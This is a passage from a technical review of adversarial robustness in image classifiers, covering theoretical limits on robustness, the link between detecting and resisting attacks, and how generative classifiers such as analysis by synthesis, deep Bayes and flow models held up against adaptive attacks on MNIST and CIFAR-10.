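Gilmer and colleagues prove that a small error rate is enough to cause this. If any model has accuracy p on the inner sphere in n dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(p) / √n

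where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. With n = 500, an error rate of 1% gives a limit of 0.10. Reducing the error rate to one in ten million raises the limit only to 0.23.

Almost all of a high-dimensional sphere's surface lies close to its equator, wherever the poles are placed. A model's errors would be as far as possible from the other points if they all lay in a cap around one pole. But in 500 dimensions, a cap that covers 1% of the surface reaches down to about 0.10 of the radius above the equator, so most points are near its edge.

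The limit does not apply to a model that makes no errors. A classifier that measures an input's length and draws the boundary at 1.15 is one such model, and it withstands any change smaller than 0.15. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) obtains a nearly perfect robust classifier for this dataset from the distances between points. Gilmer and colleagues also trained a simpler network, whose units square their inputs, and with 50 million training points it found a boundary with no errors. With one million, its boundary was wrong along more than 300 of the 500 axes, but a test on 20 million random points found no errors.

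### A limit for data from a smooth generator

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, derive a similar limit for data that come from a generative model. Their generator turns a latent code of d normally distributed numbers into an image. It is smooth in the sense that moving the code by a distance t changes the image by at most L × t. If no class makes up more than half of the data, then for any classifier

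share of images whose label changes within a distance η ≥ 1 − √(π/2) exp(−(η/L)²/2)

For η = 2L, the right-hand side is 0.83, so at least 83% of the images have another image within a distance of 2L that gets a different label. If L is 1 and the image vectors are about as long as their latent codes, 2L is about 20% of an image's length for d = 100 and 2% for d = 10,000. The generator also produces the nearby image, so the attack stays within the data distribution.

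A perfect generator could still help somewhat. Fawzi and colleagues modify a classifier so that it labels the generator's closest output to each input instead of the input itself. If an attack that stays within the distribution has to change an image by at least s, then any attack on the modified classifier has to change it by at least s/2. To see why, suppose an attacker moves a real image by a distance t. A perfect generator can output the original image, so its closest output to the attacked image is no further than t from it, and therefore no further than 2t from the original. If 2t is less than s, that output has the same label as the original. Leaving the distribution therefore lets attackers at most halve the change they need, but attacks within the distribution remain possible.

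Fawzi and colleagues used an image generator with 100 latent variables to measure how much smaller a change can fool ordinary networks when it is allowed to leave the data distribution. The CIFAR-10 figures give the size of change needed to alter the label of a quarter of the images, as a percentage of the average image norm.

| Classifier | Changed image comes from the generator | Any changed image |
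|---|---|---|
| Theoretical upper limit | 10% | 10% |
| Wide ResNet | 0.59% | 0.02% |
| Wide ResNet with adversarial training | 0.83% | 0.20% |

For the ordinary network, staying within the distribution makes the required change about 30 times larger. This is good evidence that attackers normally benefit from leaving the distribution. But a change of 0.59% is still small, and a defence that relied on spotting unlikely images would miss it. Both networks are far below the theoretical limit, so the limit doesn't explain why they are so easy to attack.

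It is uncertain whether the limit applies to real photographs. *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models* (2020) argues that the limit requires images of different classes to have nearby latent codes, which may not be true if the image manifold is not smooth. Fawzi and colleagues themselves note that a generator with a separate function for each class can avoid the limit. They add that if small changes never alter how people classify an image, natural images cannot come from a generator that is both smooth and very high-dimensional.

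### A nearly perfect model that an attacker can fool

Gilmer and colleagues attacked discriminative networks, and a generative classifier might fail differently. In *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) point out that such a classifier may give a misclassified input a low likelihood under every class, so a reject rule would catch the mistake. They constructed a counterexample to show that even a highly accurate model does not guarantee this.

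The data have d = 1,000 dimensions and two equally common classes. Inputs lie in a ball of radius 1, in a thin shell between radius 1 and radius 1.1, or in an outer shell between radius 2 and radius 3. Each class is spread evenly within each part. The model describes class 1 perfectly but treats class 0 as spread evenly over the ball and the thin shell together. The table shows how each class is divided among the three parts for one choice of weights.

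| Part of the space | Class 0, true share | Class 0, model's share | Class 1, true and model's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, radius 0 to 1 | 10⁻⁴ | 4 × 10⁻⁴² | 10⁻⁷ |
| Thin shell, 1 to 1.1 | 0.9999 | almost exactly 1 | 0 |
| Outer shell, 2 to 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.9999999 |

The model's share for class 0 in the ball is tiny because volume grows rapidly with radius in 1,000 dimensions. Enlarging a ball's radius by a factor of 1.1 multiplies its volume by 1.1¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 2.5 × 10⁴¹, so the inner ball makes up about 4 × 10⁻⁴² of the larger one.

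Each class spreads evenly within the ball, so the odds there are the ratio of the shares. The true odds are 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁷, or 1,000 to 1 in favour of class 0. Under the model, they are 10⁻⁷ to 4 × 10⁻⁴², or about 2 × 10³⁴ to 1 in favour of class 1.

Nearly half of all inputs belong to class 0 and lie in the thin shell, where the model labels them correctly. The attacker can move any of them into the ball with a change of no more than about 0.1. The correct label is still class 0, but the model assigns the changed input to class 1 with near certainty. The input's likelihood under the model rises by a factor of about 2 × 10³⁴, so a rule that rejects unlikely inputs accepts it.

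The model is nonetheless an extremely good fit. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log-ratio between the true and modelled probabilities, which is 0 for a perfect model. For class 0 it is

10⁻⁴ × ln(10⁻⁴ / (4 × 10⁻⁴²)) + 0.9999 × ln(0.9999) ≈ 0.0086 − 0.0001 = 0.0085 nats

A nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits. The divergence for class 1 is 0, so the average over the two classes is about 0.004 nats. Reversing the roles of the data and the model gives an average of about 0.00005 nats. The log-likelihood of a CIFAR-10 image runs to thousands of bits, so nobody would notice a gap this small when comparing image models.

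Fetaya and colleagues prove that a similar example exists for any divergence above zero, any shell width and any degree of confidence, if the dimension is high enough. They call the attack undetectable because the attacked input is at least as likely under the model as a typical one. A rule that rejects only low likelihoods would miss it. In this example, a threshold that also rejects very high likelihoods would catch the attack, since the density in the ball is far higher than elsewhere, and would reject only about one real input in 20,000. The result shows that a good fit and a lower limit on likelihood can't guarantee detection in general, but it doesn't show that every reject rule must fail.

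### Why rejecting attacks is almost as hard as resisting them

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves a more general result that covers every reject rule, whether or not it uses a likelihood. The paper calls a detector robust on an input at distance ε if the detector labels the clean input correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every input within ε of it. Anyone with such a detector can build a classifier that never rejects and is robust at distance ε/2.

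The classifier runs the detector on the input. If the detector accepts the input, the classifier uses the detector's label. If not, the classifier searches within ε/2 of the input for a point that the detector accepts, and uses the detector's label for that point. If an attacker has moved a real image by at most ε/2, the search will find a point, because the original image is within ε/2 of the input and the detector accepts it. Any point it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, and the detector correctly labels all accepted points within that distance.

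Suppose every example of A on the line is exactly −1 and every example of B is exactly +1. A detector that rejects everything between −0.9 and 0.9 is robust at a distance of 1.8, because a smaller change to A's input leaves it below 0.8, where it can't be accepted as B. The new classifier gives each rejected input the label of an accepted point within 0.9 of it, and is robust at a distance of 0.9. The argument resembles one from coding theory, where a code that detects a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

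The classifier has to search for an accepted point nearby, which for a neural network can be an intractable optimisation problem, so the theorem does not give a practical classifier. Tramèr leaves open whether an efficient construction exists but considers it unlikely, at least by this method. Conversely, a classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector that is robust at ε, using a similar search.

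Tramèr argues that the theorem matters in practice because a shortage of data, rather than computation, seems to limit robustness, and the construction needs no extra training data. If a detector reached 90% on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, the theorem would give a slow classifier that reached 90% at 4/255. The best classifier of 2021 trained without extra data reached about 79% at that budget. He applied this check to 14 published detectors and found that the results reported for 12 of them implied a classifier far more robust than any known. For the Mahalanobis score of Lee and colleagues, the reported results imply a robust accuracy of at least 81% at a budget of 10/255, compared with 59% for the best known classifier. The generative classifiers of Li and colleagues are also among the 12. Most of the 14 papers had not used adaptive attacks, and later work broke several of the detectors.

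Proven results fit the theorem closely. On CIFAR-10, one classifier has a proven robust accuracy of 39% against changes of up to 4/255, and one detector has 37% at 8/255. A reject rule seems to let a defence withstand changes about twice as large, which is useful but much less than the off-distribution argument implied.

### Do real images share this geometry?

Gilmer and colleagues checked whether MNIST has the same geometry as their spheres. They constructed a set that contains 1% of the images and lies at an average L2 distance of 6.59 from a random image. An ordinary convolutional network had an error rate of 0.7%, but the average distance to its nearest error was only 1.3. The geometry of MNIST therefore allows much more robust classifiers with the same error rate, whereas the networks trained on the spheres were already close to the limit.

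Impossibility results like the one for spheres apply when the data are concentrated, meaning that any set with a non-negligible share of the data lies close to nearly all the rest. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) introduced a method for estimating concentration in real datasets from samples. According to *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021), the resulting estimates for image datasets allow far more robustness than the best adversarial training achieves, so concentration explains only a small part of the vulnerability. The estimates ignore labels, and the 2021 paper considers labels essential for determining the true limits. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, also concludes that the sphere bound alone probably does not explain practical adversarial examples.

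*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) uses "concentrated" in a different sense, to mean that most of a class's probability lies in a small volume of the input space. It proves that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is concentrated in this way. Natural images plausibly meet this condition because they fill so little of the input space, so a robust classifier for them may exist. However, no theorem guarantees that training a generative model on a finite set of photographs will yield one.

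## Did the first deep generative classifiers resist attack?

Two groups tested the idea with generative models built from deep networks. Schott and colleagues built an MNIST digit classifier called analysis by synthesis (ABS), and Li and colleagues built a family of classifiers called deep Bayes. Both groups reported that their classifiers resisted small-perturbation attacks better than ordinary networks do. In 2020 an adaptive attack defeated deep Bayes almost completely. Later attacks have also lowered some of the robustness figures for ABS, but nobody seems to have broken it outright.

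### Analysis by synthesis

ABS trains one variational autoencoder (VAE) for each digit. A VAE consists of two networks. The encoder turns an image x into a distribution over latent codes z, and the decoder turns a code back into an image. In ABS, a code has only eight numbers. A VAE cannot compute the likelihood of an image exactly, so training maximises a lower bound on it:

log p(x) ≥ E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

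Here q(z|x) is the encoder's distribution over codes, p(z) is a standard normal distribution, and E is the average over codes drawn from q. The first term is high if the codes reproduce the image well. The second is the KL divergence between q(z|x) and p(z), so it penalises unusual codes.

The obvious way to label a new image would be to run it through all ten encoders and compare the bounds. But an encoder is an ordinary neural network, and a small change to the image might fool it. ABS therefore uses the encoders only during training. To label an image, it searches each digit's latent space for the code that best explains the image. It tries 8,000 random codes, keeps the best one and improves it with 50 gradient steps. Apart from constants, the score of digit c is

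ℓ_c(x) = max over z of [−‖G_c(z) − x‖² / (2σ²) − ‖z‖² / 2]

where G_c(z) is the image that the decoder for digit c makes from the code z, and σ is the spread that the model assumes around that image. A digit scores well if its decoder can produce something close to the input from a fairly ordinary code. The label is the digit with the highest score, and a small constant added to every likelihood lowers the confidence on images that no decoder can match.

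A second version, Binary ABS, first rounds every pixel to 0 or 1, because most MNIST pixels are almost black or white. It also multiplies each digit's score by a fixed factor between 0.96 and 1.06 to improve accuracy.

### The guaranteed radius

After training, no network in ABS takes the image as input. The image affects the scores only through its distance from the decoders' outputs, which let Schott and colleagues derive a radius within which no change to the image can alter the label.

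Let y be the true digit, z* its best code for the clean image, and a the distance from the image to G_y(z*). For any other digit c, let d_c be the distance from the image to the closest output of c's decoder. Suppose an attacker moves the image by an L2 distance of ε.

The true digit can still use its old code, whose output is now at most a + ε away. Its score is therefore at least

−(a + ε)² / (2σ²) − ‖z*‖² / 2

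The other digit's closest output is still at least d_c − ε away, and the penalty on its code can't be less than zero. Its score is therefore at most

−(d_c − ε)² / (2σ²)

The label cannot change to c as long as the first number is larger than the second. Solving for ε gives

ε < (d_c² − a² − σ²‖z*‖²) / (2(d_c + a))

and the guaranteed radius is the smallest such value over the nine other digits. (The last formula in the paper contains misprints, but its two bounds lead to this one.) If σ is small, the radius is close to (d_c − a)/2, half the difference between the two distances.

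On the line, suppose that A's decoder can output only −1 and B's only +1. An input of 0.6 is 0.4 from B's output and 1.6 from A's, so the guaranteed radius is half the difference, 0.6, which equals the input's distance from the boundary at 0. The ideal classifier of Yang and colleagues uses the same reasoning, giving each input the label of the nearest member of any class. ABS replaces the complete set of possible images with the outputs of a decoder.

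The mean radius on the MNIST test images was 0.69 for ABS and 0.60 for Binary ABS. Schott and colleagues cite a mean guarantee of 0.48 for an earlier network with about the same accuracy. When changes were measured by the largest change to any pixel, the median guarantee was only 0.06.

These figures fall slightly short of proof because they depend on the search finding the closest possible output of each decoder. If it misses a closer output for a wrong digit, d_c and the radius both come out too large. Schott and colleagues consider the estimates very tight, because an eight-dimensional space is easy to search and ten runs with different random seeds gave nearly the same mean. But that agreement doesn't rule out an error shared by all ten runs.

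### Results on MNIST

The guarantee covers only small changes, so most of the evidence for ABS comes from attacks. The search makes exact gradients impractical to compute, so Schott and colleagues estimated them numerically, transferred attacked images from other networks, and used the Boundary Attack, which needs only the classifier's labels. They also designed the Latent Descent attack specifically for ABS. It finds the best-scoring wrong digit, moves the image 1% of the way towards that digit's reconstruction, and repeats until the label changes. It then moves the image back towards the original as far as possible while keeping the wrong label.

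For each image, they kept the smallest successful change that any attack had found. The comparison includes an adversarially trained network by Madry and colleagues, which was then the leading defence on MNIST. It also includes an ordinary convolutional network, the same network with its input pixels rounded, and a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training image. Every row except the first gives robust accuracies. The L0 norm in the last row is the number of changed pixels.

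| Budget | Ordinary network | Network with rounded pixels | Nearest image | Madry and colleagues | Binary ABS | ABS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 99.1% | 98.5% | 96.9% | 98.8% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| L2, 1.5 | 8% | 3% | 53% | 35% | 39% | 80% |
| L∞, 0.3 | 0% | 64% | 22% | 88% | 77% | 8% |
| L0, 12 pixels | 19% | 38% | 34% | 0% | 82% | 78% |

The best-known result for ABS is its 80% under the L2 budget. An L2 change of 1.5 is slightly larger than turning two pixels from black to white. Half of the images needed a change of at least 2.3 before ABS mislabelled them, compared with 1.1 for the ordinary network and 1.4 for Madry and colleagues' network.

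Under the L∞ budget, however, plain ABS is hardly better than an undefended network. This is expected, because its scores depend on L2 distance. Changing each of the 784 pixels by 0.3 moves the image an L2 distance of 8.4, several times what ABS can withstand.

Rounding fixes this for most images, since a pixel at 0 or 1 returns to its old value after any change smaller than 0.5. But it makes L2 attacks easier, because an attacker only has to move a black pixel just past 0.5 for rounding to turn it white. Binary ABS therefore falls to 39% under the L2 budget. Neither version does well under all three norms, although the paper's abstract reports the best robustness on each for "our approach". Rounding alone also gives an ordinary network 64% under the L∞ budget, so the VAEs account for only a small part of the 77%.

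The comparison with adversarial training also depends on the budgets. Madry and colleagues had trained their network against L∞ changes with a budget of 0.3. The median change needed to fool it was 0.34, compared with 0.44 for Binary ABS, so the ranking would reverse at a budget of 0.35. However, a network trained only against L∞ changes is a weak baseline under an L2 budget. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) reports that a network trained against L2 changes labelled 81.4% of the images correctly under the Boundary Attack. The same table gives 83% for ABS. That comparison is rough because the paper copied the ABS figures from Schott and colleagues and treats them as upper limits.

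ABS also did well on fooling inputs. Schott and colleagues started from random noise and followed the gradient towards a chosen digit, aiming for a probability of 90%. The ordinary network and the adversarially trained one both reached it on images that no person would recognise, but ABS did not. They show examples but give no counts, though the formula for the score gives a good reason to believe the result. Every score falls with the squared distance to the nearest decoder output. When an image is far from all the outputs, the added constant dominates and each digit gets a probability of about 10%. The acceptance regions are therefore closed around whatever the decoders can produce.

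### Deep Bayes

Li and colleagues wanted a cheaper method that could handle more than digits. They also asked whether robustness depends on how a model connects the image x, the label y and the latent code z. The joint distribution p(x, z, y) can be split into factors in several ways, and they tried seven. Four give generative classifiers:

| Name | Factors | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| GFZ | p(z) p(y\|z) p(x\|z, y) | The code influences the label, and both influence the image |
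| GFY | p(y) p(z\|y) p(x\|z, y) | The label influences the code, and both influence the image |
| GBZ | p(z) p(y\|z) p(x\|z) | The code produces the label and the image separately |
| GBY | p(y) p(z\|y) p(x\|z) | The label influences the image only through the code |

The B stands for "bottleneck", because all information shared by the image and the label must pass through the code. Li and colleagues note that ABS has the same structure as GFY. The other three models were discriminative and served as comparisons. Two start from p(x), which cancels when they compute the label, so their predictions do not depend on how likely the image is. The third one models the image but predicts the label directly from the image and the code.

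To classify an image, a generative version needs p(x, y) for each label, which means adding up p(x, z, y) over all possible codes. Deep Bayes estimates this sum by importance sampling. For each label, the encoder proposes K codes that probably matter, and the classifier computes

p(x, y) ≈ (1/K) Σ p(x, zₖ, y) / q(zₖ|x, y)

Dividing by q keeps codes that the encoder proposes often from counting too much. A softmax over the logarithms of these estimates then gives the label probabilities. With K = 10, this takes far less computation than trying 8,000 codes for every digit. But it uses the encoder for classification again, which Schott and colleagues had avoided because an attacker can fool the encoder.

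All versions labelled more than 98% of clean MNIST digits correctly. For photographs, Li and colleagues reduced CIFAR-10 to two classes, aeroplanes and frogs, because their fully generative classifiers did poorly when given all ten. Accuracy on this easier task was above 90%, and the researchers attacked the 1,577 test images that every model had labelled correctly.

The generative versions generally resisted white-box attacks better than the discriminative ones, and fooling them took larger changes. On the two CIFAR-10 classes, when each pixel value could change by up to 0.1, about three times the usual 8/255, GBZ kept 65.6% accuracy under PGD, while the other three generative versions kept between 22% and 26%. A variant of PGD with momentum, which carries over part of each step into the next, reduced GBZ's accuracy to 37.6% and that of the others to about 15%.

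On MNIST, the "more robust" classifiers were still not very robust at the usual budget of 0.3. The next table gives the accuracy of the four generative versions at that budget. The third column shows a transfer attack, which uses a substitute network trained on the classifier's labels. The last column shows an attack that estimates gradients from the classifier's scores.

| Classifier | White-box PGD | White-box, with momentum | Transferred PGD | Estimated gradients |
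|---|---|---|---|---|
| GFZ | 7.7% | 9.0% | 61.9% | 68.2% |
| GBZ | 30.8% | 5.0% | 66.8% | 79.0% |
| GFY | 5.5% | 6.7% | 56.4% | 55.9% |
| GBY | 8.9% | 1.5% | 68.5% | 71.0% |

Every version fell below 10% accuracy under at least one white-box attack, far short of the 88% that the adversarially trained network achieved in the ABS tests.

The attacks in the last two columns test for gradient masking, which could have let them do better than the white-box attacks. They did much worse, and Li and colleagues concluded that gradient masking was unlikely to explain the robustness. The check is reasonable but covers only one warning sign. It can show that exact gradients are more useful than estimated ones, but a differently designed white-box attack might still do much better than PGD. Adding momentum to the attack lowered GBZ's accuracy from 30.8% to 5.0%, which suggests this is possible.

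Another warning sign, which Tramèr and colleagues later pointed out, was that accuracy on MNIST stayed above zero even when the attack could change each pixel by up to 0.5. A change of that size can turn any digit into a uniform grey square, so a competent attack should leave hardly any correct labels.

Li and colleagues combined the classifiers with the three reject rules described earlier, setting each to reject 5% of clean training images. On MNIST, the rules based on likelihood caught the attacked digits once the changes reached 0.3, which is plainly visible. On the two CIFAR-10 classes, the same rules missed attacks of 0.1, which are also visible. An attack designed to find small L2 changes was easier to catch on MNIST. It stops just across the decision boundary, where two digits are almost equally probable, and the rule based on output probabilities rejected more than 95% of its images.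 In these tests, the attacker did not know about the reject rules.

They then tried attacking the classifier and the reject rule together. This attack lowered the detection rate but also fooled the classifier less often, which they took as a sign that an attack could not beat both at once.

Finally, they extended the method to all ten CIFAR-10 classes by modelling the internal features of a pretrained VGG16 network instead of pixels. Accuracy stayed at around 90%, and the resulting classifier appeared clearly more robust than VGG16 itself.

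### The adaptive attack

Tramèr and colleagues attacked GBZ, the version that had seemed most robust, using the original code and models. They allowed perturbations of up to 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Running PGD for longer did not help, but to their surprise, repeatedly adding random noise to a digit did. After a few thousand tries per image, accuracy on MNIST was below 50%.

The cause was the sampling. With only ten random codes per label, the scores vary so much that the classifier mislabels a clean test digit 5% to 10% of the time by chance. An attacker could submit the same unaltered image until the classifier got it wrong. Drawing more codes would fix this but make every prediction slower.

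They next looked for attacked images that would fool the classifier reliably. For each code, the logarithm of the ratio in the importance-sampling formula is a sum of four terms:

log p(x|z) + log p(y|z) + log p(z) − log q(z|x, y)

The first term measures how well the code reproduces the image, the second how well it predicts the label, and the third how typical the code is. The fourth corrects for the encoder's choice of code. PGD had been optimizing all four at once, combined through exponentials, logarithms and random draws. When Tramèr and colleagues compared the terms across labels, they found that only the second varied enough to matter.

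The factors of GBZ help explain this. Neither p(x|z) nor p(z) contains the label, so these terms can differ between labels only if the encoder produces different codes for them. In practice, the label depended almost entirely on the network that predicts it from the code, and the model of the images that GBZ learns had little influence.

Tramèr and colleagues ran PGD against the label term alone, averaging over 100 codes instead of 10 to reduce the noise. Accuracy fell below 5% on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, and the attacked images still fooled the classifier when it went back to drawing 10 codes. They also tested the reject rule based on output probabilities, which had performed best in the original paper. Although the attack ignored this rule, the rule caught only 20% of the attacked images on MNIST and 10% on CIFAR-10.

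To also get past the reject rule, they first tried to minimise the quantity it measures, but this was slow and didn't work. They then took a clean image from another class and altered the attacked image until the classifier's internal values matched those of the clean one. On CIFAR-10, matching the outputs of the label network fooled both the classifier and the reject rule in 99% of cases. A simpler version matched the VGG16 features and succeeded in 100%.

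Feature matching works against other rules too, because the CIFAR-10 classifier receives only the VGG16 features. If an attacked image of a frog has the features of a real aeroplane, everything computed from them, including the likelihood, will also look like a real aeroplane's. A better density model of the same features would not have helped, because the weakness is in the network that produces them.

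On MNIST, each attacked digit fooled both the classifier and the reject rule with 90% probability. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that random sampling explained the remaining 10%, since the classifier also fails on clean digits up to 10% of the time. They fixed the random draws, which didn't change the classifier's accuracy, and ran PGD on the label term until the image also passed the reject rule. This raised the success rate to 100%.

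### Attacks on analysis by synthesis

Tramèr and colleagues did not attack ABS, and they leave open whether their methods would work on it. The attack on the label term has no direct counterpart in ABS, because ABS has no network that predicts the label from a code. Each digit's score depends on how well that digit's own decoder can reproduce the image. ABS also has no internal features to match, because it compares pixels.

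The claim of robustness to changes in a few pixels has been weakened most. Schott and colleagues tested it with their Pointwise Attack, which adds black and white specks until the label changes and then restores as many pixels as it can. *Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) instead used a random search that requires only the classifier's scores. The search sets 12 randomly chosen pixels to black or white, then repeatedly swaps some of them for others, keeping a swap if it reduces the correct digit's lead. With 10,000 queries and five restarts per image, it lowered the accuracy of ABS to 45% and Binary ABS to 49%.

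The 2018 figures were 78% and 82%, although Croce and colleagues quote them as slightly lower, at 69% and 77%. They tested only 100 digits, so the new figures could be off by several points, but the drop is too large to be chance. They conclude that the ABS models are less robust than people had believed. ABS still keeps some advantage here, because even the weaker Pointwise Attack reduced the ordinary network to 19% and the adversarially trained one to 0%.

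The L2 result has held up better. *On Breaking Deep Generative Model-based Defenses and Beyond* (Chen, Xie and Zhu, 2020) gives a way to get usable gradients from the search for a code. An attacker needs to know how the best code would shift if the image changed slightly. Tracing this through hundreds of search steps takes a lot of computation, and the gradient signal weakens along the way. The paper's "inversion attack" runs the search to the end, takes five steps back from the solution, and then runs those five steps forward again. It traces the image's effect only through this short stretch. The paper proves that, under mild conditions, the result approximates the true gradient.

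They compared it with the Latent Descent attack on a task with two digits, 3 and 5. Their pixel values run from −1 to 1, so their distances must be halved to match those of Schott and colleagues. The average L2 change needed to fool the classifier fell from 3.08 to 2.43 with codes of eight numbers, as in the original ABS, and from 2.67 to 1.95 with codes of 32 numbers.

The paper's title overstates this result. The attack needs changes about a quarter smaller, which shows that earlier tests were too lenient, but the changes are still large. Chen and colleagues themselves say that ABS remains about as robust as adversarial training. Their numbers can't be converted directly into a new figure for the original classifier, because they trained their own networks, used two digits instead of ten and attacked 100 images. Other attacks had already closed part of the gap. In the 2018 tests, the median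 change was 2.7 for Latent Descent alone and 2.3 for all the L2 attacks together. The 80% at a budget of 1.5 is probably somewhat too high, but there is no sign that it would collapse.

Chen and colleagues also found that ABS became easier to fool as the codes got longer. With 32 numbers per code, the decoder trained on 3s could produce a passable 5. They describe such codes as "holes" in the latent space, where a decoder generates images unlike any it was trained on. Restricting the search to codes common in the training data did not help significantly. ABS relies on each decoder being unable to generate the other digits, so a more flexible generative model can make it less robust.

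These holes also affect the acceptance regions, which are closed around the decoders' outputs, because some of those outputs may not be proper digits. The guaranteed radius does not depend on the quality of the decoders' images, and none of the later attacks contradicts it. Chen and colleagues needed changes that were on average several times larger than 0.69.

The original networks may still have an undiscovered weakness. Croce and colleagues attacked them only as a black box, because they judged that calculating exact gradients would take too much computation. There seems to be no published gradient attack on the full ten-digit classifier.

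### Do ABS and people see the same digits?

Besides robust accuracy, Schott and colleagues claimed that ABS fails in ways that make sense to people. The smallest changes that fooled it often made a digit look halfway between two digits, whereas those that fooled the adversarially trained network were visible but meaningless. If ABS classified digits as people do, it should also change its label whenever people change theirs.

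*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) tested this by trying to change the labels people give to images, rather than the classifier's labels. The attack slightly shifts and rotates training images of other digits to find the one most similar to a test digit, then changes the test digit to look as much like it as the limit on pixel changes allows. Forty people labelled the results. When each pixel could change by up to 0.3, at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit for 21 of 100 images. At 0.4, they did so for 37.

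The table shows how often each classifier gave the same new label as the people did on the images that they had relabelled.

| Budget | Ordinary network | ABS | Binary ABS | Adversarially trained network (L∞) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞, 0.3 | 33% | 14% | 0% | 0% |
| L∞, 0.4 | 51% | 18% | 8% | 16% |

These results come from a small number of images, but both versions of ABS agreed with people less often than the undefended network did. They kept the old label after the digit had become a different one. The adversarially trained network did the same, so the problem is not specific to generative classifiers.

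The usual way of counting robust accuracy undermines the figures for large L∞ budgets, because it treats the original label as correct however the image has changed. At a budget of 0.4, where Binary ABS had a robust accuracy of about 60%, a classifier can gain robust accuracy by calling an image a 3 after most people have started to read it as an 8.

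## Why did the robustness fail on natural images?

Schott and colleagues tested ABS only on digits, and Li and colleagues' fully generative classifiers worked on photographs only when CIFAR-10 was reduced to two classes, aeroplanes and frogs. Between 2019 and 2021, three research groups built generative classifiers that could label all ten CIFAR-10 classes or the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. When the groups attacked these classifiers, they found small changes that fooled them on nearly every image.

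### Flow classifiers on digits and photographs

Fetaya and colleagues built their classifiers from Glow, which is a flow: an invertible network f that turns an image into a list of equally many numbers, f(x). They gave each class y its own bell curve over these lists. The likelihood of an image under a class is then

log p(x|y) = log p(f(x)|y) + log |det J(x)|

The last term corrects for how much the network stretches or squeezes the space around x. It is the same for every class, so it cancels in Bayes' rule, and the label depends only on how well f(x) fits each curve.

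The most accurate version correctly labelled 99.3% of clean MNIST digits and 84.0% of clean CIFAR-10 images. Fetaya and colleagues added a rule that rejects images with a low likelihood. It accepts every real MNIST test image but rejects 21.4% of real CIFAR-10 test images.

The experiments used two attacks. The Carlini–Wagner attack follows gradients to find a small L2 change that flips the label. The Boundary Attack starts from an image that already has the wrong label and moves it towards the original, using only the classifier's outputs. Each attack also had a version designed to get past the reject rule. The Carlini–Wagner version added a penalty on unlikely images. The Boundary Attack version treated "rejected" as an eleventh class and started from a real image of another class, because the rule would reject the usual random starting image.

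The table shows the results for a slightly less accurate version of the classifier. The L2 budget was 1.5 on MNIST and 0.13 on CIFAR-10, about a quarter of the usual 0.5.

| Attack | MNIST, fooled | MNIST, fooled and accepted | CIFAR-10, fooled | CIFAR-10, fooled and accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 100% | 0% | 97% | 0% |
| Boundary | 82% | 43% | 100% | 67% |
| Carlini–Wagner, evading the rule | 100% | 17% | 99% | 6% |
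| Boundary, evading the rule | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

The last row was the same for the most accurate version. Fetaya and colleagues conclude that their models are robust on MNIST but lose this robustness completely on CIFAR-10.

The CIFAR-10 result is convincing, but the MNIST result is not. The plain Boundary Attack ignores the reject rule, yet it got 43% of the digits past that rule. The modified attack had a 0% success rate because it isn't allowed to pass through a rejected image on its way to the original, so harmful changes may still exist. Without the reject rule, the Carlini–Wagner attack fooled the flow on every digit, while ABS had kept 80% accuracy at the same budget. The flow was therefore much weaker than ABS on the same dataset, and the move to photographs cannot explain that difference.

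The low figures for Carlini–Wagner in the "accepted" columns are also doubtful. On CIFAR-10, an attack without gradients got past the rule every time, while one with exact gradients did so only 6% of the time. The gradient attack was therefore probably poorly suited to the task.

### What a label is worth

Fetaya and colleagues blame the way generative models learn. Maximum-likelihood training minimises a loss that splits into two parts:

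−log p(x, y) = −log p(x) − log p(y|x)

The first part of the loss is about 7,500 nats for a CIFAR-10 image. If a model ignores the label and gives each of the ten classes a probability of 10%, the second part is log 10, or 2.3 nats. Ignoring the label therefore adds only about 0.001 bits per dimension, and researchers usually report this measure to two decimal places. A confident wrong label can increase the loss without limit, so keeping the classes close together is safer.

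The label matters more on the line because each input is a single number. If every input came with another 3,071 numbers, drawn from the same bell curve for both classes, a model that learned everything except the difference between A and B would lose only 0.34 nats out of more than 4,000.

The training results fit this argument. With plain maximum likelihood, the flow reached 96.9% accuracy on MNIST but only 56.8% on CIFAR-10. Giving the label term a much larger weight raised CIFAR-10 accuracy to 83.2% but worsened the likelihood by 0.07 bits per dimension. That is about 215 bits per image, whereas knowing the label can save at most 3.3 bits. The same change raised the accuracy of PixelCNN++, which predicts an image one pixel at a time, from 25% to 86%, and also worsened its likelihood.

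*Training Normalizing Flows with the Information Bottleneck for Competitive Generative Classification* (Ardizzone, Rother and colleagues, 2020) describes how plain training pulls f(x) towards the centre of its own class but does not push it away from the other centres, so the centres tend to collapse together. The paper's loss adds that push by multiplying the label term by a weight. With a weight of 3,072, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, the error rate fell from 61.75% to 10.27%, compared with 6.51% for an ordinary residual network of similar size.

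Ardizzone and colleagues did not test adversarial attacks, but they generated images from each class to see what the classifier had learned. The frog images contained only textures, so they infer that the classifier recognises frogs by texture alone.

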